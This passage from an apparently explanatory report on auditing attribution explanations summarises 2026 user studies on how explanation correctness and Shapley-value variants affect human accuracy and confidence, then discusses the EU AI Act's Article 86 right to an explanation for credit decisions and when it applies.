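| Known failure modes | Unrealistic rows in free shuffling; small changes in output barely affect the loss |

The list is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and some items fit this audit loosely because the list is meant for scores that explain single predictions. It omits three things an auditor should add: the audit question in plain words, the share of applicants left out, and the number of tests.

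### What readers do with attributions

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model better. They showed 200 participants line charts in which a peak or a valley at one place determined the class. Highlighting marked the region that supposedly drove a simulated AI's decision. Depending on the group, 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighting was in the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 new charts.

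| Correctness of the highlighting | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent. Even with perfect highlighting, some participants did no better than chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlighting. To find out whether a client has understood a report, an auditor should therefore ask the client to predict the network's response to a few new edits, instead of asking whether the report was clear.

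*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions about risk, including real fraud cases. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, either without an explanation or with one of eight kinds of Shapley value. The models were logistic regressions and boosted trees, not neural networks. None of the eight kinds measurably improved accuracy. A moderate gain is still possible, since the highest odds ratio was 1.19, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7.

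Some explanations did make people more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating rose by 58 per cent with conditional replacement and by 55 per cent with counterfactual replacement, which takes its values from altered rows that would get a different prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the added confidence could lead analysts to rely too much on the model. They calculated the scores with a fast approximation that was least accurate for these two kinds of explanation. In their benchmarks, its most important feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63 per cent of the time for conditional replacement and 53 per cent for counterfactual replacement.

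Participants found the scores clearest when the replacement rule drew each missing feature independently, and least clear with a baseline of zero. Common measures of explanation quality, such as deletion curves, did not predict higher clarity or confidence. An auditor should therefore choose the replacement rule that suits the question, even if readers prefer another one.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

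The EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions in EU and national law, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

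It is not entirely clear when the Article 86 right starts to apply. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not listed among the exceptions. But the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules were due in August 2026 until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The right depends on the system counting as high-risk, so a refused applicant may find it hard to use before December 2027.

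Article 86 does not mention attribution scores. A chart of Shapley values alone would probably not be enough, because it would not show the applicant the lender's cutoff for refusal or whether an employee reviewed the network's output.
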